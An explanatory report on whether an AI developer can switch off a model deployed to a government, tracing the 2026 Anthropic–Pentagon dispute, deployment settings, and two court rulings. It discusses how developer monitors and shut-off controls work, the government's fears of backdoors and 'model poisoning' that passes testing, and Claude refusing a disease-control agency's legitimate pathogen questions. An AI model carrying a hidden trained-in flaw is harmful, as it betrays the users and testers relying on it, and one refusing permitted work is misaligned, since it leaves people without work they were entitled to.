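# Whether an AI developer can safely keep the right to switch off a model deployed to a government

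## What it means to switch off a model that a government is using

Governments buy access to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, from a small number of companies. In the United States these include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Each developer publishes a usage policy that restricts what customers may use its models for, and keeps some power to cut off a customer who breaks it. A developer may want this power so it can stop misuse. Governments object to it when they are the customer, because an army or a ministry does not want a private firm to be able to stop a tool in the middle of its work.

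The disagreement between Anthropic and the Trump administration became public in February 2026. After the company refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the administration designated it a supply chain risk, as Toh and Mullins (2026) recount in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it allows agencies to exclude the supplier. The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic could switch Claude off at all, which depends on where the model runs and on what "switching off" means.

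### A right and an ability

A developer has a shut-off right if its contract with a customer allows it to end or suspend the customer's use of a model. It has a shut-off ability if it has the technical means to stop the model from running for that customer, and it can have either one without the other.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers could close the government's account in a minute, even if the contract has no suspension clause. The company would be in breach and might owe damages, but officials would still lose access to the model. The opposite case arises on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet, where the developer may have a contractual right to end the service immediately but cannot reach the model to shut it down.

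The difference between having the right to switch off a model and being able to do so matters for how governments write their rules. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered national security agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system on which personnel depend, or to disable or degrade it. The order also covers material changes made without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the order concerns ability, removing a suspension clause from a contract would not satisfy it if the developer still hosted the model. An air-gapped copy might satisfy it even if the clause remained.

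### Five ways a model can stop serving a customer

The most formal way to switch off a model is to end the contract or decline to renew it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its standard contract for organisations, let the company end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. To end it for a material breach, Anthropic must describe the breach and allow 30 days to fix it. It may end the contract immediately only if it reasonably believes that the law forbids the service. OpenAI grants its business customers access for the contract term, so an agreement that isn't renewed ends on a date both sides know. Restoring service afterwards requires a new agreement or a ruling. Under Anthropic's terms, disputes go to arbitration if 45 days of informal talks fail, though either side may ask for an injunction.

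Suspending an account is much faster. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, its Safeguards Team monitors use, and the company may warn a customer or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" its access if it suspects a violation. Under OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, customers who break the rules may also lose access. For a suspension, Anthropic's commercial terms require only a reasonable belief that the customer is breaking the rules. The company promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and accepts no liability for the consequences. It may also suspend access for reasons unrelated to misuse, such as an attack on the service or a material rise in the cost of providing it.

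A developer can suspend a customer's access abruptly. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* that all 60 employees using Claude at a company called Belo lost access at once, after an email that did not say which rule the company had broken. Belo could appeal only through an online form. A suspension like this lasts until the developer lifts it. Throttling is milder because it only lowers the number of requests a customer can make. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls that work while a model is in use, lists Anthropic's published limits as running from 50 requests a minute in the lowest tier to 4,000 in the highest numbered tier.

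A developer might also disable a running copy of the model by connecting to the machine it runs on. This takes seconds with a live connection and a shutdown mechanism built in beforehand. An expiring licence or key could stop the model on a preset date without a connection. Whether the customer can undo the shutdown depends on who controls the machine. A customer with its own copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may be able to restart the model.

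Refusals stop a model one request at a time. Developers train models to decline certain tasks, and a safety stack of filters, classifiers and monitoring can also block a request or an answer. A refusal comes within seconds, without anyone at the developer having to decide anything. Whoever operates the filters can loosen them quickly. Trained-in refusals are part of the weights, so they stay with the model wherever it runs until someone retrains it. Ansari cites research in which fine-tuning, a further round of training on new examples, disabled them.

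To a military customer, a model's refusal to answer can look like a small shut-off. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported, based on documents obtained through a lawsuit, that the Pentagon had sought "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the signed contract, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, warn that an operator who sees the system only through the supplier's documentation may be unable to work out why it suppressed an answer.

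Last, a developer can withhold new versions. The customer can keep using the model it has, but that model becomes outdated. How soon this matters depends on the pace of the field, and the Pentagon thinks it matters quickly. In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models "months or years old" and ordered a schedule with suppliers for putting new ones in place within 30 days of public release. The developer can reverse the decision at any time by delivering the new version. Withholding puts more pressure on a customer that uses an online service, because developers also retire old versions there, and a customer refused the new one may end up with no model.

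### Four places a model can run

On the developer's own online service, the customer sends requests over the internet and the developer's computers answer them. The developer holds the account, the model and the safety stack, so it can switch the model off in any of the five ways.

Many agencies instead reach a model through a government cloud that a third party runs. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells models from several developers through a service named Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies each developer's model into accounts that only Amazon staff operate. The developers cannot enter those accounts or see logs, prompts or answers. The cloud company also holds the power to suspend access. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS reserves the right to cut a customer's access to any model, or to the whole service, if the customer breaks the applicable terms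 or ignores AWS's questions.

When a customer uses a model through a cloud company, the developer may need that company's help to cut the customer off. In a commercial case from 2023, OpenAI suspended the account of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, while it investigated a report that ByteDance had used GPT models to build a competitor. But most of ByteDance's use ran through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and *OpenAI suspends ByteDance's account* (2023) ends with the reporter asking Microsoft whether it would do the same. Agencies that use a model through a cloud company also depend on that company for new versions. In Microsoft's government cloud, they can get only the models listed in *Azure OpenAI Service and features in Azure Government*.

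The government, or a contractor working for it, runs the copy of a model deployed on an air-gapped classified network. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility, no technical ability to intervene and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed its technology, as Axios reported in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*. The Pentagon saw the risk differently, but Anthropic's description fits what is known of such controls. Ansari rated twenty of them against different opponents, and found seventeen inadequate and the other three only partly effective against a state that itself operates the system serving the model.

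The fourth setting is a device in the field, such as a drone, a vehicle or a handheld computer. Some devices only send requests to a distant server, and switching off the model for them works as it does for the online service they use. Others carry their own copy of the model and connect occasionally. The table covers only this second kind.

| | Developer's own service | Third-party government cloud | Air-gapped network | Device with its own copy |
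|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract | Works after notice | Works if the cloud company removes the model | Ends permission; the copy still runs | Ends permission; the copy still runs |
| Suspending the account | Works at once | Cloud company decides | Does not work | Does not work |
| Disabling a running copy | Works at once | Cloud company decides | Only through a limit built in beforehand | At the next connection, or through a built-in limit |
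| Refusals | Work; developer can adjust them | Trained-in ones work; cloud company runs outer filters | Trained-in ones work; developer cannot adjust them | Trained-in ones work; developer cannot adjust them offline |
| Withholding new versions | Works slowly | Works slowly | Works slowly | Works slowly |

### One violation, followed through all four

Suppose a domestic agency obtains the phone-location records of several million citizens and uses Claude to name everyone who repeatedly visited certain addresses. Anthropic's usage policy forbids tracking people's physical location without their consent, including through "analysis of previously collected data". It permits aggregated or anonymised analysis that does not serve a forbidden purpose, so counting travellers per district from the same records would probably be allowed. Anthropic may agree different restrictions with a government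 customer if it judges the safeguards adequate, but this example assumes that it has not done so for this agency.

Anthropic has a fair chance of noticing a violation on its own service. Its monitoring could flag the requests, and the commercial terms oblige the customer to answer reasonable questions about its use. An agency that broke the job into small, innocuous-looking steps would be harder to catch. Once Anthropic reasonably believed a violation was under way, it could suspend access the same day. How much else the agency lost would depend on how it had set up its account. The terms let Anthropic suspend "any portion or all" of the service, and Ansari describes controls that can act on a single workspace or access key. If the location project had its own workspace, Anthropic could close only that, but if the whole agency shared one account, the staff who draft benefit letters or translate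 documents would lose Claude along with the analysts.

If a government used a model through a third-party cloud, Anthropic would probably not know how it was being used, though the cloud company might. For the Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models, AWS retains all traffic for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it, and its staff may read what the checks flag. Eligible customers are exempt from retention until the end of 2026, and AWS cautions that its services vary by region, so a government region may work differently. These arrangements change quickly. The June 2026 version of AWS's *Data retention* required customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. By the July version, AWS had labelled that sharing "legacy" and did the human review itself. Some developers require human review as a condition of access.

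Microsoft's cloud has had larger gaps in monitoring. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, its staff do not review flagged prompts from customers approved for modified monitoring. *Diff Insight Report* (2024), a log of edits to Microsoft's documentation, records that in 2024 the company also told government customers that not all of its abuse monitoring ran in their cloud and that they were responsible for their own safeguards. If a cloud company did spot the location project, that company, rather than the developer, would decide whether the work broke the developer's rules. Microsoft typically lets a customer explain or fix the problem first, except in severe or repeated cases. Anthropic could press the cloud company to act or try to withdraw the model from that cloud, but withdrawal would also cut off agencies that had done nothing wrong.

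On an air-gapped network, Anthropic would learn of the project only if someone such as an official, contractor or journalist told it. The model might refuse some of the requests if their wording revealed the purpose. The company could also complain, end the contract and withhold the next version, but the location analysis would continue in the meantime. Later, everyone on the network would fall behind, including the intelligence analysts and logistics planners who shared the model with the people who had misused it.

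If the same search ran on handheld computers that officers carry on patrol, each with its own copy of the model, the developer would see nothing unless a device connected and sent back its logs. The developer could refuse to update the devices, or disable them at the next connection if it had built in the means. Disabling them would also take away the officers' translation and first-aid tools, possibly in the middle of a shift. For equipment that moves or applies force, Anthropic already requires customers to ensure that the machine stops or holds a safe state if it loses its connection. That rule protects bystanders from the machine, but it does not help an officer who needs an answer from the model.

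### When the contract allows any lawful use

Everything so far assumes that the usage policy binds the agency. It would not under an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for whatever the law permits, with no further limits from the developer. In the January 2026 strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, and called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

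The term takes away one ground for using a right to shut off the model. It leaves any ability to do so in place, and the developer might still have the right to suspend a customer who did not pay or who broke the law. If the law lets the agency buy and search location records, the imagined project does not breach the term. If the law is unclear, the developer has to form a view on a legal question, usually without seeing the facts, against a customer with its own lawyers.

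Civilian purchasing rules have moved the other way. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a clause that would have given the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred refusals based on a supplier's own discretionary policies. It dropped both provisions in June, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

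### Safe for whom

A shut-off right can be safe for one group and dangerous for another. The government's argument puts first the soldiers and officials who depend on the service, and the citizens who depend on them for a payment or an ambulance. They all need time to move to a replacement. Eight months after the designation, Toh and Mullins found it still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement for Claude, and cited reports that it was struggling to remove the model from critical systems. Wei and Shu propose a test any buyer could apply in advance: whether the mission can continue if one supplier withdraws.

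The people whom misuse would harm, like the citizens in the location records, need the model switched off quickly. A wind-down period, a fixed time during which service continues after notice of termination, protects people who rely on the service by giving the customer time to find a substitute. But it also gives the agency another one to three months to finish its list of names. Stopping one project and leaving the rest running would ease this conflict, but the developer would need to see what each project is doing, and in three of the four deployments it mostly cannot.

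The developer faces risks of its own. If it never acts, it breaks the promise made in its usage policy. If it acts on a mistaken suspicion, it may harm people who did nothing wrong. It may also lose the customer, because NSPM-11 directs agencies to terminate, as far as the law permits, their contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct at odds with the memorandum, with waivers of at most a year. Even an unused right carries some of this risk because, as Wei and Shu argue, the possibility of withdrawal shifts bargaining power towards the supplier, and a government that notices will try to shift it back. The memorandum's effect will depend on individual contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the administration plainly wanted an easier way to get rid of a contractor, and that she was "waiting to see what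 that looks like in a clause" (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, 2026).

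## The Pentagon's claim that Anthropic could switch off Claude in wartime

To justify designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, Pentagon officials argued that the company might disable Claude while American forces were relying on it. Two lawsuits over the designation have made public much of the evidence on whether Anthropic had the means to do this. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin reviewed the government's file and ruled for Anthropic. A month later, an appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different statute, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

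### Two restrictions and a deadline

The US military began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's security agency also cleared the company to support top secret projects after vetting it for 18 months.

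The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed the military to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. It still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon worked under both restrictions without treating them as a security risk.

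In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

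Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026 made that demand a rule for the whole department. On 24 February he met Amodei. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, was there, and the government has not disputed her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

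Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said in the same post that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

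### What the Pentagon alleged

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth's announcement, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He argued that the company could disable Claude or change how it behaved "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of back doors (hidden ways into a system) and of "drift", a gradual worsening of the model as Anthropic introduced new data. Judge Lin found nothing in the government's file that described, even in outline, how Anthropic would do any of this.

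Michael also argued that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto", the Pentagon's phrase for a supplier's power to block a military use. He treated a contractual right as an ability. To show such a veto, the government needed evidence that Anthropic had asked for a say in operations or tried to take one. It cited a remark in a meeting and a question an Anthropic executive had asked.

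Michael later told the court that at the meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. On his account, an officer might have had to call a private firm for permission in the middle of an operation. *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic's opening filing in the appeals court, denies that the company ever asked for an approval role in operational decisions and says it proposed contract language disclaiming any veto.

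Even by Michael's account, Anthropic was offering to relax its rules case by case. That would have worked poorly for a commander with minutes to decide, and the Pentagon had good reason to turn it down. But if a commander had acted without calling Anthropic, he or she would have broken the contract, and Claude would have kept running.

The other incident concerned a real operation. Michael wrote that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in it, although the existing terms clearly allowed that use. He was referring to a comment that an executive, whom he did not name, had made to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. Judge Lin could not tell from the file whether the executive doubted Claude's competence for the task, objected to the operation on legal or moral grounds, or had some other concern. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to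 stop Claude's use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

The appeals judges gave more weight to this kind of friction. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April cited a recent disagreement over military uses of Claude as one reason for not suspending the designation while the case went on. A question like the executive's may well make a customer doubt a supplier's goodwill, but it is weak evidence of what the supplier can do to a running model. If anything, an executive who has to ask a contractor about an operation probably cannot see it from the company's own systems.

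Michael also cited Anthropic's public statements as signs of hostility. The company answered that a real saboteur would have quietly signed the Pentagon's terms and kept its access. That argument is persuasive about Anthropic's intentions in early 2026 but less so about the future, because a company's leaders can change their minds and a military has to plan for that. Michael's memorandum is also hard to reconcile with the email he sent Amodei about the latest draft contract on 4 March, two days after the memorandum was dated, in which he wrote, "I think we are very close here".

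### What Anthropic could reach after delivery

Most of the technical evidence comes from a court declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, which Judge Lin set out at length. According to Ramasamy, Anthropic trains a Claude model and hands it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test the model before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate the intended work and compare its answers with baselines from other models and with what people would say. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

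Once the Pentagon approves a model and puts it into service, the model does not learn from use or change on its own, so the "drift" in Michael's memorandum could not happen to a copy already running. Anthropic cannot log in to alter the model or shut it down, and it cannot send a small update as makers of ordinary software do. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon tests before deploying it.

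Anthropic also cannot see what the military does with Claude. Unlike the commercial version, Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts, and the monitor cannot block an answer or change the model's behaviour. If a Pentagon office had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, the monitor might have recorded many high scores, but nobody at Anthropic would have known.

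The government's ability to check this evidence matters because Ramasamy works for Anthropic, whose conduct was in dispute. The government and its contractors ran the systems that Ramasamy described, so they were well placed to contradict the declaration. They did not, and the government's lawyers relied on the declaration's description of the testing in their own argument.

The D.C. Circuit also directed both sides to explain whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch and could influence the models only before the Pentagon put them into operation. In a further declaration, Michael listed ways he thought the company could still affect a model after delivery. One was through Anthropic engineers with security clearances, who might work on a model inside a Pentagon system. The company's lawyers answered that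 only the Pentagon could give those engineers access, and that they would work under its oversight. An engineer with access could presumably do damage, but the Pentagon can prevent this by keeping the engineers out.

### How the government's position changed

On 17 March, while opposing Anthropic's request for a preliminary injunction, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. He filed a second declaration on 24 March, but in its section on Anthropic's access to and control over the model, he no longer claimed that the company could shut it off and discussed only the risk from updates. When the two sides later asked Judge Lin to decide the case, the government's lawyers wrote that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern". She took this as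 a concession that the danger of interference during an operation had been "entirely unfounded".

The government was left with the possibility of "model poisoning", in which a supplier deliberately trains a hidden flaw into a new version and delivers it. The new version might behave well in testing and fail later, in a situation the testers had not tried. Testing cannot completely rule this out, because testers can try only a small share of the prompts a model may receive.

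The government gave little reason to expect Anthropic to plant a flaw in Claude, and no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss one. The Pentagon had been auditing the Anthropic software it already used, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found anything. The Pentagon also decides when a new version goes into service, so it could have kept the model it had already tested and declined every later one. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, but said it could no longer trust Anthropic.

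Poisoning is also a separate problem from a shut-off right. A clause allowing any lawful use would not prevent it, since a dishonest supplier could sign the clause and tamper with the model anyway. The government's lawyers came close to saying so when they argued that the risk existed whatever the Pentagon's contractual rights were. In March they had told the same court that the designation would not have happened if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's term, as Anthropic pointed out on appeal. It is hard to see why accepting the term would have removed a risk of secret tampering.

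### The refusals at the disease-control agency

The government's lawyers repeatedly cited one episode in which Claude stopped serving a federal customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using a general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The CDC has legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, but a model trained for the general public may treat such questions as a threat, which is probably what happened.

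When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners to let the agency use the model for its mission. Amodei told Michael during the negotiations that the issue was "almost resolved". Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with how the company had handled them.

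So the episode does not support the allegation that Anthropic would cut off a customer it disagreed with. It does show how a government user can lose part of a service without anyone deciding to withdraw it, and then need the developer's help to restore it. Claude Gov reduces this problem, because Anthropic trained it to work with classified material that the commercial version may refuse, but does not eliminate it. The D.C. Circuit observed that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, and that Claude contained built-in safeguards against uses the company considered harmful. An officer who met an unexpected refusal on a classified system could rephrase the request or use another tool, but removing the refusal itself might have to wait for a new version.

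### Seven months to remove Claude

On 5 March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. The order also applied to contractors' work for the military. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members had to re-engineer products they sold to the government because Claude was part of them. The court cases did not halt the removal. Lin's preliminary injunction in March left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and the parallel designation stayed in force throughout.

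Some civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked access on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. An office that mainly uses Claude to draft or summarise documents can block it easily, and its staff can go back to working as they did before.

The military had built Claude into its main intelligence and data systems. Analysts used it to sort satellite images and drone footage and to help identify possible targets, according to 吳's *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk based on BBC reporting. A former defence official told the BBC that such tools were not "plug and play" and that removing one after integration was painful. The Pentagon had to choose another model and test it on classified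 systems before moving the work across. In June, three months after the removal order, it was still testing candidates from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Accounts differ on when the Pentagon finished moving off Claude. By September, officials were saying they had moved about 90% of classified work to other models. Vincent (2026) reported on 11 September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that officials expected to move the rest by October. The BBC's sources said the military was using Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran. The Pentagon then confirmed it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

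Later in the autumn, Toh and Mullins cited reports of a difficult removal, but those reports fit the months before October better than the period afterwards. The Pentagon most likely completed the removal in early October 2026, about seven months after the order and a month past the deadline, though evidence of a system it missed would change that conclusion. The Pentagon's confirmation does not establish whether the replacement is adequate, because a department can stop using one model before another does the job as well.

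These seven months are the best evidence for the Pentagon's side. Michael was right that a sudden stop would have done harm, although he was wrong about how Anthropic could stop Claude. The Pentagon needed all that time to prepare substitutes, even though Claude kept working in the meantime. In an emergency it could surely have moved faster by testing less or doing some of the work by hand, but this would have done some harm to the operations that depended on Claude.

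The same months also provided a rough test of the allegation. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, had lost its agreement, and stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue. If it had both the means and the will to interfere, it would most likely have done so then. On 27 August, Judge Lin found that the government had still identified no sign that Anthropic had tried. This is consistent with Ramasamy's description but does not prove that Anthropic lacked the means, especially as Trump had threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not cooperate during the phase-out.

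### Which means of stopping Claude Anthropic had

A model can stop serving a customer in five ways, and Anthropic clearly lacked the two that could have stopped all of the military's work with Claude at once. It could not disable a running copy, and it had no account to suspend because the Pentagon and its contractors controlled who could use the copies on military systems.

Anthropic did have some power to end its contractual relationship with the Pentagon. At the least, it could have declined to renew the two-year agreement when it expired in 2027. The Pentagon would then have lost permission to use later models, and perhaps the current one, though the installed copies would have kept working. But the Pentagon cancelled the agreement first.

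Anthropic could train Claude to refuse certain tasks before delivery, and the Pentagon could test for those refusals and reject the model if it found too many. After delivery, Anthropic could not add or remove refusals.

Anthropic had full control only over whether to release new versions. Withholding them could have left military users well behind over a year or two, but it would not have interrupted an operation already under way, which was the danger Michael described in March.

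## Two courts on whether a supplier's restrictions are a security risk

Two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon could lawfully label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation on 27 August 2026. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. Hegseth had designated the company under two statutes that define a supply chain risk in different words, which explains much of the split. The rest arose because the judges understood the same events differently, especially why Hegseth acted and how much power training Claude gives Anthropic over the Pentagon.

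### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to break into classified Pentagon networks, according to the legal-analysis site Lawfare. It lets the defence secretary exclude a company from work on the military's most sensitive computer systems, which Just Security lists as those used for intelligence, command and control, and weapons. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies across the federal government.

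| | 2011 law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what effect | Spying on, denying, disrupting or otherwise degrading the system's function | Spying on, denying, disrupting or otherwise manipulating the product's function, use or operation |
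| Which technology | Sensitive military systems | Information technology that federal agencies use |
| Who hears a challenge | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit only |

Much of the D.C. Circuit case depended on whether "manipulate" means no more than shaping how something works. If it does, a company that openly declines to supply a feature may be a person who manipulates a product to deny one of its uses, even though it is hardly an adversary subverting a system.

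Under either law, the secretary must also find that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The 2018 law normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond before the decision. An agency head may delay both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.

Anthropic had to split its challenge between two courts because Congress had reserved cases under the 2018 law for the D.C. Circuit. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, Anthropic challenged the designation under the 2011 law, Trump's order to all agencies, and Hegseth's order to military contractors before Judge Lin.

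### Judge Lin's ruling

By August the government no longer disputed that Anthropic had no access to a model in service. In a ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin also took it as undisputed that the usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technically.

Lin held that, on those facts, Anthropic did not meet the 2011 definition. Sabotage depends on the victim not knowing about it, whereas Anthropic had written its two restrictions into a contract and then defended them in months of emails to the Pentagon. Lawfare similarly calls the statute's key terms "espionage verbs" that describe covert and hostile acts. Officials said they no longer trusted the company, but she found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model".

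The Pentagon could also have taken the obvious milder step of switching suppliers. Lin stressed that it was free to choose any AI vendor it liked. Hegseth had instead forbidden military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including work unconnected with the military. Lin ruled that he had no authority to order such a boycott. The government conceded that it had made procedural errors in the designation, and she found that these were not harmless.

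Lin's most serious finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon may drop a supplier for many reasons, but the First Amendment forbids it to punish one for criticising the government. She concluded from what officials had said and done at the time that they wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance". Hegseth's earlier threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude implied that the model was essential. Even in August, officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, in a range of sensitive settings, which they would be unlikely to do if they truly feared sabotage.

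Courts sometimes weigh a government contractor's right to speak against the government's interests as a customer. Lin held that this test, known as *Pickering*, did not apply to Anthropic, and that the government would have lost under it anyway. She also found that officials should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before designating it, because they had not shown that urgency justified acting first. Anthropic lost on a separate claim that the government had violated the separation of powers.

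### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals judges had been sceptical of Anthropic's case since the spring. On 8 April they refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. They were comparing the harm a wrong interim order could do to each side, and did not decide the main legal question. The issues they called "novel and difficult" included what counts as a supply chain risk, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

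The appeals court did agree to hear the case quickly. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He began with the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude, whereas Lin had concentrated on the contract. Anthropic admitted building in these limits, which had blocked requests from government users more than once. Katsas also cited the recent dispute over a military operation overseas, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He wrote that the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would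 perform as it needed.

The majority then held that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant. The judges accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). This makes some practical sense, because an analyst whose software refuses a request during an operation has the same problem whether the developer acted from conscience or malice.

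Anthropic answered that it had no remote switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this view, a developer can deny use of a model without access to the running copy, by building the restriction into the next version, which the customer will eventually have to adopt.

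The judges also accepted that Hegseth could exclude Claude completely without working out which uses were dangerous. They reasoned that a narrower order would have required a "granular inquiry" into how each of the Pentagon's main contractors might use the model, and that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay, cost and uncertainty. The statute allows an exclusion only when less intrusive measures are not *reasonably* available, and the majority evidently thought that a slow and expensive alternative did not qualify. But if ordinary administrative trouble is enough, an agency could rule out a narrower measure in almost any large procurement.

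### Where the courts disagreed outright

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in the 2011 law. It could hold that Anthropic met the 2018 definition without contradicting her ruling that the company did not meet the 2011 one. The difference in wording does not explain the constitutional rulings.

Both courts treated Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety as protected speech. Lin found that officials had punished the company for it, while the D.C. Circuit found that they had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term they considered essential. The government said in March that accepting the term would have prevented the designation, which supports the D.C. Circuit's explanation. Lin's explanation better fits the measures that went beyond military supply, because a wish for unrestricted military software doesn't explain why a defence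 contractor should stop using Claude in its payroll department. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion, which covers the Pentagon's own contracts and the work that contractors do for it.

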